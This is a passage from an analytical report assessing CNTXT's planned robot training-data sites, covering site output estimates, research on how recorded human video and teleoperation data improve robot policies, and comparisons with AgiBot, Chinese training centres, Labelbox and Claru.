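Staff can also use the mock rooms to record corrective demonstrations, and can change one condition at a time. If the robot clears the table with the lamp on but fails with it off, they know to record more demonstrations with it off. In a working hotel, the light, the crockery and the guest's belongings may all change at once, which makes the cause of a failure harder to identify.

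After each attempt, someone has to put the cup, plate, glass and napkin back. *DexHub and DART* (Park, Bhatia and colleagues) compared ordinary teleoperation with a simulated version that resets at the press of a button. People collected data 2.1 times as fast in the simulation. Part of the gain may have come from easier controls, but resetting was one of the main delays the researchers set out to remove. A purpose-built room can't be reset instantly, but keeping spare crockery within reach and a second table ready while someone lays the first can shorten the wait.

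Testing takes up even more of a site's time. West writes in *The data layer tax for robot learning* that even a small real-world test of a policy takes hours or days. Allshire and colleagues ran 50 trials per task. If each trial took two minutes and each reset one minute, that would occupy a robot for two and a half hours. Even then, if 15 of the 50 trials succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 43%. A customer who wants to know whether a new policy is slightly better than the last would need far more trials.

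A mock room lacks other people's mess. Its designers will remember the napkin but may not think of a phone charger wound round the cup, and staff who clear the same table hundreds of times will probably settle into the same quick routine. On Y Combinator's site, Sureform, a start-up that records employees in hotels, warehouses and laundromats, makes much the same argument for real workplaces as CNTXT. Both companies sell such recordings.

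The two kinds of place can serve different stages of training. Labelbox, another data company, offers varied video of people for a model's early training, expert teleoperation for later training, and standardised tasks for tests. If the work were divided this way, KLKT and KPTUR would supply the early data, and CNTXT's new sites would be most useful for later training and tests.

### How many hours a site could produce

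A realistic estimate of a site's output allows for the time that operators lose between recordings. Assume that a site has 100 stations, each with one operator, and runs for 16 hours a day in two shifts. Half of that time goes into recording, and 80% of the recordings pass. The daily output is then

100 × 16 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 640 accepted hours

or 16,000 in a month of 25 working days. The assumption that half the time goes into recording roughly fits the results of Park, Bhatia and colleagues, if most of the time that their simulation saved was time spent on resets.

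The inputs are multiplied together, so a 10% change in any of them changes the output by 10%. Some of the assumed values might be further off than others. The ranges below are also guesses, and each row changes only one input.

| Input | Assumption | Plausible range | Accepted hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations | 100 | 25 to 150 | 4,000 to 24,000 |
| Share of time spent recording | 50% | 25% to 75% | 8,000 to 24,000 |
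| Hours open per day | 16 | 8 to 20 | 8,000 to 20,000 |
| Share of recordings accepted | 80% | 50% to 95% | 10,000 to 19,000 |
| Working days per month | 25 | 22 to 30 | 14,080 to 19,200 |

The number of stations affects the result most, changing it by a factor of six, and CNTXT could easily disclose the station count. Testing would lower the output further. If 20 of the 100 stations tested policies all day, the total would fall to 12,800 hours.

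Staffing would be a large expense. Two shifts at 100 stations would need 200 operators. They would work 40,000 hours a month to produce 16,000 accepted hours, or two and a half hours of labour for each accepted hour. In California, RoboForce's *Data Collection Operator (Swing Shift)* (2026) offered $30 to $35 an hour for similar work. At that rate, labour alone would cost $75 to $88 per accepted hour. Wages in the UAE may be much lower, but CNTXT hasn't said what it pays its operators.

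The estimate is probably too high for a new site. At 640 hours a day, the site would produce as much data in six working days as Allshire and colleagues collected in total. Over a year it would produce 192,000 hours, nearly twice the minimum size Scale AI gave Davison for its own collection.

Contributors at home could still record far more than the imagined site. Claru reports over 344,000 accepted hours of household video from more than 31,000 people, or about 11 hours each. At that rate, CNTXT's 100,000 contributors would record 1.1 million hours, which would take the site nearly six years. Some of them may never have filmed a chore, though, since KLKT also pays people to photograph handwritten Arabic. Demand for this kind of video is already larger. According to 조, one American robot data company wanted a South Korean supplier to analyse at least 7.3 million hours a year, about 38 times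 what the site would record.

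## Whether more recorded data makes better robots

Buying millions of hours of recordings makes sense only if robots trained on them work better. Mohammad Abu Sheikh is confident that they will. He told Al Bayan that robots now lack both data and good hardware. Two well-known roboticists doubt that recording more human work will supply the data robots need. Ken Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks nobody can record enough soon. Rodney Brooks of MIT, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the recordings leave out something that skilled hands depend on.

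### A gap of 100,000 years

*Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares robot data with the internet text and pictures that large vision-language models learn from. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all that material. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings and took just under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset of the same size as the internet material would take about 100,000 years.

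Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disputes only how soon. The arithmetic depends on collection staying at the same pace and on a robot needing as much data as a language model.

The pace of data collection has changed since the article. In November 2025, three months later, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, or 59 years of data per year. The time needed to reach 100,000 years depends much more on how fast that rate grows than on the size of today's datasets. It would take about 1,700 years at a fixed rate, but about 11 if the rate doubled every year.

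Generalist's hours aren't quite comparable with Goldberg's figure, which was for teleoperated robots, because Generalist's recordings come mostly from people wearing or holding devices. Generalist also heads one part of its announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", a conclusion that serves its interests because it wants customers to believe its models are ready.

The amount of data a robot needs is harder to estimate. Nobody has shown that an hour of reading is worth the same as an hour of folding towels. Some of the 100,000 years is also already available to robots, because a policy can start from a model trained on internet images and then use robot data mainly to learn movement. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers in Beijing and Shanghai used the same demonstrations to train several policies to pour water. The robot scored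 0.03 out of 1 when the part of the policy that processes images learned from scratch. It scored 0.90 when that part came from a model already trained on ordinary images and was then adjusted along with the rest of the policy.

Goldberg also considers YouTube, which holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. But recovering exact finger movements from flat pictures is very difficult, and Goldberg doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. CNTXT's recordings should be easier to use than YouTube's, because the camera sits near the wearer's eyes and the contributor is trying to show the task. Goldberg's objection about recovering exact finger movements still applies to them.

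Goldberg has a stake in the argument too, because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which builds package-sorting robots by combining machine learning with traditional engineering. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarise the dispute between specialists who want more data and those who want more traditional engineering.

### What a camera can't record

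Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous however many billions investors spend on training them. The argument depends on the role of touch. In its report on the argument, Fortune (2025) notes that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch. A video of a hand holding a glass doesn't record the signals from these receptors.

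This would be a problem even with unlimited video. Write *o* for what the camera sees, *z* for what the fingers feel and *a* for the next movement. A person chooses *a* using both *o* and *z*, but a policy trained on video has only *o*. The best it can learn is

P(*a* | *o*) = Σ P(*z* | *o*) P(*a* | *o*, *z*)

where the sum runs over everything the fingers might have felt. Suppose half the lidded paper cups in a dataset are full, and people squeeze the full ones harder. Full and empty cups look the same, so the policy learns to squeeze hard half the time. Another ten thousand hours of video would measure that half more precisely, but the policy still wouldn't know which kind of cup it was holding.

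The robot can work around this by lifting the cup, seeing it slip and gripping again. It may also have its own sensors, such as torque sensors in its joints, but only recordings made with robots would train the policy to use them.

The best reply to Brooks is the performance of GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026. Its base model learned from over half a million hours of recordings of people wearing low-cost devices, and from no robot data. Engineers then trained it on about one hour of robot data for each task. The table compares its success rates with those of the earlier GEN-0 and of a version of GEN-0 trained only on the task itself, without the recordings of people.

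| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the most informative, because the main difference between the two versions is pretraining on recordings of people, which more than tripled the success rate. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. GEN-1 had more data than GEN-0, but also more computing power, better training methods and practice on real robots, and Generalist doesn't separate their effects.

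Generalist gives no trial counts for these percentages, but it reports long runs without human help, including 200 boxes folded in a row. A robot that succeeded exactly 99% of the time would have about a 13% chance of folding 200 in a row, so either the true rate is higher or the run was lucky. The company also says some tasks it tried never reached 99%.

These results are strong evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot fiddly work. They are weaker evidence against Brooks's claims about humanoids. Generalist's later demonstrations came from people using a pair of handheld grippers, and a gripper has far fewer ways to hold a box than a five-fingered hand. A person holding a gripper can also feel when it makes contact, so the recorded movements reflect touch even if the recording doesn't contain it. Someone filming a chore with CNTXT's phone app can feel the objects too, but software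 has to estimate the finger positions from the video.

### More hours or more places

A supplier that wants to sell better data can record the same task more often or in more places. The clearest comparison of the two is the 2024 work on data scaling laws, which used over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

The researchers collected the demonstrations with a handheld gripper. Most of their analysis used two tasks. In one, the robot poured water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it picked up a computer mouse and placed it on a mat, facing forward. For each task they recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in every place. They trained policies on recordings from one, two, four, eight, 16 or all 32 places, using anything from a small fraction of those recordings to all of them. They tested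 each policy in eight new places with new objects.

Testers gave each step of the task up to three points, and the score was the share of the possible points the robot earned. They ran several policies in random order from the same starting positions, which made it harder to favour one.

The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

*Y* = β*X*^α

Here *Y* is one minus the score, *X* is the number of places, and β and α are numbers fitted to the results, with α below zero. On the mouse task, the policy scored about 0.93 after training in 32 places. The researchers calculated that it would need 1,191 places to reach 0.99. *Y* would then fall from about 0.07 to 0.01, so quadrupling the number of places roughly halves it. They didn't test the prediction, and they fitted the curve to only six points.

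Repeating the task in the same place helped much less. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 places. Adding more objects in each place helped when there were few places but made little difference once there were 16.

The researchers then applied their rule of 32 places and 50 demonstrations per place to folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded the data for both tasks in one afternoon. In 40 trials per task across eight new places, the robot succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90% with chargers. The success rates for the original two tasks were 85% and 92.5%.

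This is a reason for CNTXT to prefer its partners' workplaces and its contributors' homes to its mock rooms, at least for collecting demonstrations. If it recorded one task 5,000 times in ten mock rooms, then on these results about 500 of the recordings would do nearly as well. Staff could change the lamps and clutter in those ten rooms, but that would give only some of the benefit of recording in a new place.

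The finding comes from policies that each learned a single task of two or three steps. The researchers expected harder manual tasks to need more than 50 demonstrations per place. They didn't study robots that do dozens of tasks and follow instructions, as a hotel robot would have to.

GEN-0 allowed a test on a far larger scale. Generalist trained versions of the model on different amounts of data and then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. The error followed another power law:

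*L*(*D*) = (*D*ᶜ / *D*)^α

*L* is the error in predicting the next recorded movement, *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*ᶜ and α are fitted for each set of tasks (α is positive here because *D* is in the denominator). If α were 0.1, an invented value, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth. Under such a law, more data keeps helping, but each further improvement takes more data than the last.

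However, prediction error is a doubtful measure of how well a robot performs. It was considered and rejected for the 2024 experiments because it often failed to match the robot's actual performance. A policy can predict most movements well and still make a single error that ruins the task, such as dropping a glass. Generalist therefore also ran trials on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching, and found that more pretraining raised the success rate in these trials too. It published most of those rates only as a chart. The best models, which reached 99% on some tasks, were trained on over 550 hours of data for the task itself as well as the full pretraining set.

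Whether more data helps also depends on the size of the model. In Generalist's tests, models with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) soon stopped benefiting from extra data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. A customer with a small model could therefore gain very little from buying another hundred thousand hours of data from CNTXT.

### Learning from video of people

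Most of the data CNTXT can supply in volume today is video of people at work. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a robot can learn from such video. The work took place at Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds robot models.

The team started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model already trained on a large collection of robot data. They recorded 14 hours of video with cameras on people's heads and wrists. Each set of recordings showed something the robot data didn't cover, such as a kitchen the robot had never been in. They trained the model further on an even mixture of the human video and the most similar robot data, and compared it with a model trained on the robot data alone.

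| Task | Shown only in the human video | Hours of video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spices on a rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 3 | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar bedroom | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New kitchen items | 3 | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 5 | 57% | 78% |

The figures for the spices and the dresser are the share of attempts that succeeded completely, while those for the table and the eggs are the share of objects that ended up in the right place. A robot that ignored colour would sort about half the eggs correctly, so 57% is close to chance.

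Each figure comes from 20 to 40 trials. With 30 trials per policy, chance could easily produce a 12-point difference between two equally good policies. The improvement on the spice rack is much too large to be due to chance, the one on the dresser is probably real, and the one on the table is less certain.

Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on none, a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the variety in their data for that type of robot. Human video didn't help the models pretrained on a quarter or less, but it clearly helped those pretrained on three-quarters or more. Adding data from other types of robot increased the benefit further. The researchers' explanation is that a model pretrained on little variety processes human hands and robot arms as unrelated, while broader pretraining lets it match the same action in both. This fits Pertsch's warning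 to Davison that human data isn't enough on its own.

CNTXT therefore needs customers who already have plenty of robot data, or it needs to be able to supply some itself. The possible need to supply that data is a better reason to build sites with robots in them than any the company gives in its announcements.

The value of human video also varied by task. For the eggs and the dresser, it worked almost as well as the same amount of robot data. For clearing the table, the score reached 65% with robot data but only 25% with human data alone. The wrist cameras helped with the table and the dresser but made little difference to the other two tasks. This is mildly encouraging for KPTUR, CNTXT's head-and-wrist device, if its wrist unit contains a camera.

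Two details of the method make the results less applicable to CNTXT. The people in the videos repeated set tasks and kept their hands in view, so the recordings were closer to ordinary robot demonstrations than to footage of a cleaner's working day. The researchers also found it too difficult to judge from the video how far a person's hand was open, so the robot learned from robot data alone when to open and close its gripper, which is the part of the job where touch matters most.

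A newer experiment used over a hundred times as much video. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gathered about 18,000 hours of first-person video and kept about 1,850 hours after cutting it into complete actions and discarding clips with poor image quality or unreliable hand tracking. To measure the effect of adding human video, they kept the robot data fixed and trained two models on between 1% and 100% of the human video: a vision-language-action model and a *world-action model*, which predicts the next few moments of video along with the robot's movements.

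With the full set, the two models' errors in predicting where the wrist should go fell by 20% and 19% on recordings from a real two-armed robot. In 240 trials in simulated kitchens, a hundred times as much human video raised the success rate from 38.3% to 43.8% for one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other, or 13 and 14 extra successes. Two equally good models could easily differ by four or five points over 240 trials, so neither result would be convincing alone. Since both models improved and their prediction errors also fell, the effect is probably real but small.

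Three hours of video from one kitchen helped Kareer and colleagues' robot more than 1,800 hours helped these models. The comparison is rough, since the robots and tests differ, but a plausible reason is that the three hours showed the kitchen where the robot would work, while the 1,800 hours showed people doing many different things in many places. A hotel chain that wants robots in its own rooms might therefore gain more from a few days of recording there than from a large general library. CNTXT's partner network would suit that kind of recording.

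Yuan and colleagues also measured errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position, which didn't fall consistently as the amount of human video increased. This is the best experimental support for Brooks's position. The researchers suspect that finger positions estimated from video are too inaccurate to show small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. Sensor gloves or better cameras could help if inaccurate tracking is the main cause, but they won't help much if the cause is the missing sense of touch.

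Other findings in the study favour a company with CNTXT's background in labelling. Models learned better from clips cut into complete actions than from whole recordings, and from detailed descriptions than from two-word labels naming the action and the object. Models trained on a single source of human video made errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as those of models trained on a similar amount from several sources. But the researchers acknowledge that the robot data also differed between those runs, so variety accounts for only part of the gap.

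Some studies are more favourable to human video. Yuan and colleagues cite EgoScale (2026), which reported that robots handled objects better as the amount of human video grew, and HumanScale (2026), in which carefully selected human recordings outperformed an equal amount of robot data in pretraining. They add that such studies are hard to compare because they use different robot data, models and tests.

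### Fewer demonstrations, and simulated ones

A supplier also has to worry about how much data each new task will need. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that can copy a single demonstration without further training. The model receives the demonstration, which lasts three to twelve seconds, as input along with what the robot currently sees. Across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. After brief training on five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations, it succeeded 83% of the time.

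The 2024 researchers needed 1,600 demonstrations for the towel task. Their robots were working in new places with new objects, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Generalist's, and Generalist calls its own tasks simple and its success rates modest. Still, the trend toward fewer demonstrations per task is bad for anyone hoping to sell thousands of recordings of one task. It is better for anyone selling broad data, because GEN-1.5 learned quickly only after more than eight months of pretraining on recordings from homes, warehouses and factories.

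Simulation may also take some of the task-specific business. Goldberg thinks simulated data works for robots that walk or fly but is unreliable for robots that handle objects. Friction, for example, depends on tiny features of a surface, and no simulator gets all of them right.

GEN-1.5 avoids part of the problem. Generalist recorded demonstrations in a simulator and used them as examples for the real robot. The robot then performed the tasks, even when its hands and the sizes and positions of the objects differed from those in the simulation. The model had seen no simulated data in pretraining. The simulated demonstrations did not need accurate friction because they only showed the robot what to do, and the model had already learned about real contact from real recordings. These examples show that the method can work, but Generalist does not report a success rate for them.

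These results support CNTXT's argument that simulation alone isn't enough, but few customers would rely on it alone. A customer would more likely buy broad recordings of real work once, then produce task-specific examples in a simulator at almost no cost. That customer would buy a lot of video from CNTXT but very little time at its new sites.

### Robots that learn from practice

A robot that can already do a task badly can produce its own training data. Ordinary imitation makes every recorded action more likely, including the fumbles. Learning from practice adds a score. In one simple form, training looks for

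θ̂ = arg max Σ *w*ₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ; θ)

where *w*ₜ is large when an action led to a better result than expected and small when it led to a worse one. If the robot grips a box by the corner and the fold goes well, that grip becomes more likely.

Learning from experience allows a robot to outperform the people who taught it. Operators steering a robot remotely tend to move slowly, and a policy that copies them will be slow too. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, against about 34 for GEN-0, and Generalist says the newer model can work faster than its demonstrations. The company attributes this partly to learning from experience, and also to a new way of running the model and pretraining on people moving at full speed. In Generalist's own comparison, which used similar but not identical boxes, Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, which also learns from practice, took about as long as GEN-0.

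Goldberg's remedy also relies on practice. Goldberg would use conventional engineering to make a robot reliable enough for one useful job, put it to work, and save everything it records. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then steps in. Over four years, the machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years (about 193,000 hours) of data, or about seven seconds per package. That is more than two-thirds the size of GEN-0's training set.

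Ambi collected its data as a by-product of sorting packages for paying customers, whereas CNTXT has to pay someone for every hour. If many robots become able to do enough paid work to cover their costs, their owners will collect data more cheaply than any supplier could. But all of Ambi's hours show packages, which is why Goldberg proposes moving outwards from one skill to the next. A hotel robot would also need somewhere to practise before it could do paid work, and CNTXT's mock rooms could provide that. If CNTXT places robots with its partners, as Abu Sheikh intends, it might also collect data from robots at work, provided that the contracts give it the rights.

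### The "diversity collapse" patent

Al Bayan reports that CNTXT has applied for a US patent on a method for dealing with "diversity collapse", the company's term for the inability of robots trained on limited datasets to adapt when conditions change.

Researchers know this problem well and usually call it poor generalisation, or *distribution shift*, meaning that a model is used in situations that differ from those it was trained on. π0.5 learned to tidy in many rented homes but still failed most of the time in an unfamiliar one. "Collapse" is a slightly misleading word, because in the 2024 experiments performance improved steadily with each doubling of the number of places, and there was no threshold below which it suddenly dropped.

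Recording in more places is the obvious remedy, but that is also public knowledge. A patent has to cover something new, so CNTXT's method presumably does more. It might measure how varied a dataset is, choose which task or place to record next, or give rare situations more weight in training. Al Bayan doesn't report which of these, if any, the method does.

A patent application isn't evidence that a method works. Anyone can file one, and examiners mainly check whether the idea is new, non-obvious and described well enough for others to use, not whether it beats the alternatives. A web search found neither the application nor any published test of the method. The US patent office normally keeps applications confidential for 18 months, so the missing application means little. CNTXT may also have tested the method privately.

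CNTXT could test its selection method convincingly with a fairly simple experiment. It would take two sets of recordings with the same number of hours, one chosen by its method and one chosen at random from the same contributors. It would then train the same policy on each set and try both in places that neither set included. Reliably telling an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 trials per policy. At three minutes a trial, including resetting the room, the comparison would occupy one robot for 20 hours. The cost would be trivial for a company planning to spend up to $50 million, and a good result would do more to persuade customers than the patent.

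### Judging a dataset from outside

These experiments all changed the data or the training and left the robot's body much the same. They show that better data can improve existing robots, which supports half of what Abu Sheikh says. None tested whether spending the same money on better hands would help more, so they can't show whether data is now the bigger obstacle.

These studies also can't show whether CNTXT's data is good. Kareer and colleagues planned and recorded their 14 hours themselves, so they knew exactly what the recordings contained. Outsiders know almost nothing comparable about CNTXT's recordings. The number of contributors doesn't reliably indicate how many different kitchens and workshops were recorded, since one busy contributor may supply as many hours as fifty occasional ones. The company hasn't published how accurately its software tracks fingers, which is where the largest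 study found human video weakest.

Customers may discard some of the accepted hours they buy from CNTXT. Yuan and colleagues kept about a tenth of their raw video. A buyer would probably keep a larger share of CNTXT's recordings, because CNTXT has already checked them.

Generalist has published a rare comparison of data from outside suppliers. It trained the same kind of model on eight datasets from three partners, identified only as A, B and C, and measured the results on tasks that tested dexterity, practical work and generalisation. On dexterity, prediction errors with the worst dataset were less than 5% larger than with the best. Training on partner A's recordings of people doing whatever they liked gave slightly better results than training on its recordings of specific tasks. Combining partner A's two broader kinds of recording gave larger errors than using either one alone.

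By another measure, based on whether the movements a model proposes stay close to ones a person made, the same combination came first or second on every group of tasks. So even a buyer with the data, computing power and expertise may get a different ranking depending on what it measures. Generalist doesn't give the size of each dataset or the margin of error, and some of the differences may be noise.

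A supplier can't learn much about the value of its data by inspecting it. Someone has to train a policy on the data and test the policy on a robot. CNTXT could give a university laboratory a few hundred hours of recordings, chosen at random rather than by its sales team, and agree in advance that the laboratory may publish whatever it finds.

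## Existing data centres, their output and their customers

Several organisations already run sites like the ones CNTXT is planning. The best documented belongs to AgiBot, a Shanghai maker of humanoid robots, which published its recordings and tested robots trained on them.

### AgiBot World

AgiBot's site covers 4,000 square metres, over 40% more than the 30,000 square feet CNTXT has announced. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Bu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes imitation homes, shops, restaurants, offices and industrial workplaces, stocked with more than 3,000 objects. Operators used headsets or motion-capture equipment to control about 100 two-armed robots through 217 tasks. The full dataset, released in March 2025, contains 1,001,552 recordings totalling 2,976 hours.

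That is only about 30 hours per robot. At three usable hours a day per robot, the dataset would have taken ten days to record. It surely took longer, because staff had to try out each task before recording it, and AgiBot may have kept some recordings for itself. The totals average 11 seconds per recording, but Bu and colleagues give a typical length of about 30 seconds, so hours are probably a safer basis for comparing sites than counts of recordings.

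Having robots on site helped AgiBot find faults in its data. The team would record a small batch, train a policy on it and watch the robot work. One policy made the robot pause for a long time before moving. Annotators had noticed too much idle time in the recordings, so the team changed the instructions to operators and removed the idle frames. A supplier that only records people might never have noticed the problem.

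To test the dataset, the researchers pretrained the same model on AgiBot World and on Open X-Embodiment, an older pooled collection, and compared the results on three tasks. A complete success scored 1 and a partial success scored a fraction. In familiar settings, the model averaged 0.77 with AgiBot World and 0.47 with Open X-Embodiment. When the researchers moved objects, added distractions or reworded the instructions, the averages were 0.67 and 0.38. Even an early 236-hour portion of AgiBot World produced better results than about 2,000 hours of Open X-Embodiment.

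The comparison favours AgiBot because the test tasks came from its own dataset. The test robots were presumably its own too, while Open X-Embodiment draws on many kinds of robot. Part of the gain must therefore come from training on the same tasks and type of robot used in the test. That would suit a customer who owns AgiBot's robots, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain on other robots.

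Bu and colleagues also tested their quality checks on a table-wiping task. A model trained further on 528 checked recordings scored 0.18 higher than one trained on 482 unchecked recordings. The sets are nearly the same size, so the difference probably comes from the checking. This result is encouraging for CNTXT, which has checked other people's data since it started.

AgiBot lets anyone use the dataset for non-commercial purposes, so universities have little reason to pay for similar recordings. A company building a product still needs a supplier or its own collection site.

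### China's training centres

China had more than 70 embodied AI training centres in operation at the end of June and another 46 planned or under construction, according to a study by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and two other bodies, reported in Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says* (2026). The Economist's *China is spending big on training thousands of expensive but dim humanoid robots* gives a lower count of 53 from the consulting firm Interact Analysis, probably because the firm defines a centre more narrowly.

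About four-fifths of the centres have state backing, according to The Economist, and in many of them a local government buys humanoids and sells the data back to robot companies. At the first centre in Beijing, the district provided the premises and funding, and a robotics company supplied the equipment and staff, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan*. In the first half of 2026, government bodies across China bought at least $230 million worth of humanoids and related equipment, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by Notebookcheck.

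A training centre gives local officials data and can also create demand for a local factory's robots. By one estimate in The Economist, up to 70% of the humanoids that China made in the first half of 2026 went to training centres. This demand may justify the officials' spending even if the data loses money. CNTXT has no robot factory to support and would have to make its money from customers.

The Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan covers 12,000 square metres and cost 200 million yuan ($29 million), according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). In March, 70 trainers were operating 46 robots there on eight-hour shifts. Their manager, Zhang Jia, said they produced about 100 hours of usable data a day.

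Each robot therefore produced just over two usable hours of data a day, and each usable hour took 5.6 hours of trainers' work, not counting labelling. That is more than twice the labour assumed in the earlier estimate for an imagined 100-station site. The Economist found a similar loss at the centre in August, when a robot poured coffee for eight hours and produced three hours of useful data. Most of the rest contained errors that engineers didn't want robots to learn.

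The buildings are expensive relative to this output. At 100 hours a day and 300 days a year, the centre would produce 150,000 hours in five years, and the $29 million would add about $190 to the cost of each hour. More robots would lower that figure, and by August the centre was using up to 100. Robots are a fairly small part of the cost. The centre paid 350,000 yuan each for dozens of AgiBot machines, so CNTXT could buy 100 at that price for about $5 million, a tenth of its maximum budget.

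A centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, seems to have had more robots than it could use. When Reuters visited in April, it had more than 100 humanoids and a dozen trainers guiding some of them, according to *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Smart Enough to Take Your Job* (Chen, Baptista and Park, 2026). If each trainer could steer one robot at a time, nearly nine in ten were idle. By contrast, a Beijing centre had nearly 200 trainers for 100 robots, according to *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026). The visit to Liuzhou may not have fallen on a normal day, but robots were easier to obtain than people who could operate them. A novice in Liuzhou might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer 50.

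The regional government awarded the robot maker UBTech an $18 million contract to equip the Liuzhou centre. The centre aims to sell data to factories, but three of its staff told Chen and colleagues that it had no clear way to make a profit, because it was expensive to run and the data sold for low prices. Of the evidence from China, this is probably the most discouraging for CNTXT, since the employees had no obvious reason to understate their own prospects.

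Data from one robot is also hard to use on a robot with different components, Emirates247 reported. Wuhan's recordings come largely from AgiBot's machines and Liuzhou's from UBTech's. Robots also change quickly. AgiBot collected its 2026 dataset on a newer model, the G2. Jay Huang, an analyst at Bernstein Research, expects data to become easier to move between robots, and the earlier experiments with pooled data partly support this. Until that happens, CNTXT's choice of robots will limit who wants its recordings. CNTXT could reduce the risk by asking customers to send their own machines.

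The centres also have satisfied users. Zhang Haiwei, who founded a robot company in Hangzhou, told Xinhua that training data for a single use could once cost a company tens of millions of yuan, but that a local base now provides everything in one place (*China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom*, 2026). Xinhua is a state news agency and Zhang benefits from the base, but his remark suggests that robot makers value access to robots, rooms and potential customers as well as recordings. CNTXT similarly plans to connect robot developers with hotels and factories.

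There may already be too many centres. China's planning commission warned of a bubble in humanoid robotics in November 2025, according to Xiong in *Data Hunger*, and Interact Analysis has raised concerns about overcapacity. According to the study covered by Yicai Global, opening the centres was only a first step, and they also needed to be properly used.

### Recording networks outside China

American suppliers publish less about their buildings. Labelbox has a robotics laboratory in San Francisco where it builds recording equipment, trains operators and checks recordings. The company doesn't give the laboratory's floor area or number of robots. Much of its data comes from homes and workplaces, where contributors and outside partners use its equipment.

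Labelbox says it had produced more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data by January 2026. Converting this to hours requires assumptions about the number of cameras and their bit rate. One camera recording at 10 megabits a second fills 4.5 gigabytes an hour, so a petabyte would hold about 222,000 hours. Four cameras at 20 megabits a second each would fill it in about 28,000 hours. The storage total is therefore of little use to a buyer who wants to know how much work the data shows.

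Claru reports over 344,000 accepted hours of household video, covering 32 countries and more than 220 kinds of task. It sets a target for each task so that contributors don't all film the easiest ones. Its workplace programme has about 9,800 accepted hours from 2,300 people in 42 countries. Household contributors averaged 11 hours each and workplace contributors about four. Claru doesn't explain the difference, but it may be because employees need their employer's permission to film and customers might not want to appear in the video.

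The vendors supplied all these figures and use them to attract customers. The Chinese figures come from researchers, reporters and centre staff, who also had reasons to present the sites favourably.

| Operation | Space | Robots and people | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, Shanghai | 4,000 m² | About 100 robots | 2,976 hours released |
| Hubei centre, Wuhan (March 2026) | 12,000 m² | 46 robots, 70 trainers | About 100 usable hours a day |
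| First Beijing centre | 3,000 m² | Over 100 robots | No hours given |
| Liuzhou centre (April 2026) | Not given | Over 100 robots, a dozen trainers at work | No hours given |
| Labelbox | Not given | Contributor network and a laboratory | Over 1 petabyte |
| Claru, homes | Contributors' homes | Over 31,000 people | Over 344,000 accepted hours |
| Claru, workplaces | Businesses' premises | Over 2,300 people | Over 9,800 accepted hours |
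| CNTXT | 2,800 m² announced | Robots undisclosed; over 100,000 contributors, 500 partner companies | Undisclosed |

CNTXT's space would hold about 93 robots at the Beijing centre's density of one per 30 square metres, or 11 at Wuhan's density in March. If each robot produced as much as those in Wuhan, the output would be about 600 to 5,000 usable hours in a month of 25 working days. CNTXT might do better with practised operators. Knox Labs quotes about 100 delivered hours a month per teleoperation worker, nearly three times the Wuhan figure of 36. But it describes its teleoperation as pilot-scale, so it may not yet have sustained that pace with a large staff.

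### CNTXT's contributors and partners

CNTXT claims 100,000 contributors, more than three times as many as Claru has in homes. But Claru counts only contributors it has approved, and it reports how many hours of their recordings it accepted. CNTXT hasn't said whether its figure counts people who downloaded the app, submitted something or had a recording accepted. The first group could be far larger than the last. If one contributor in ten had supplied an accepted recording of physical work, CNTXT's network would be a third the size of Claru's.

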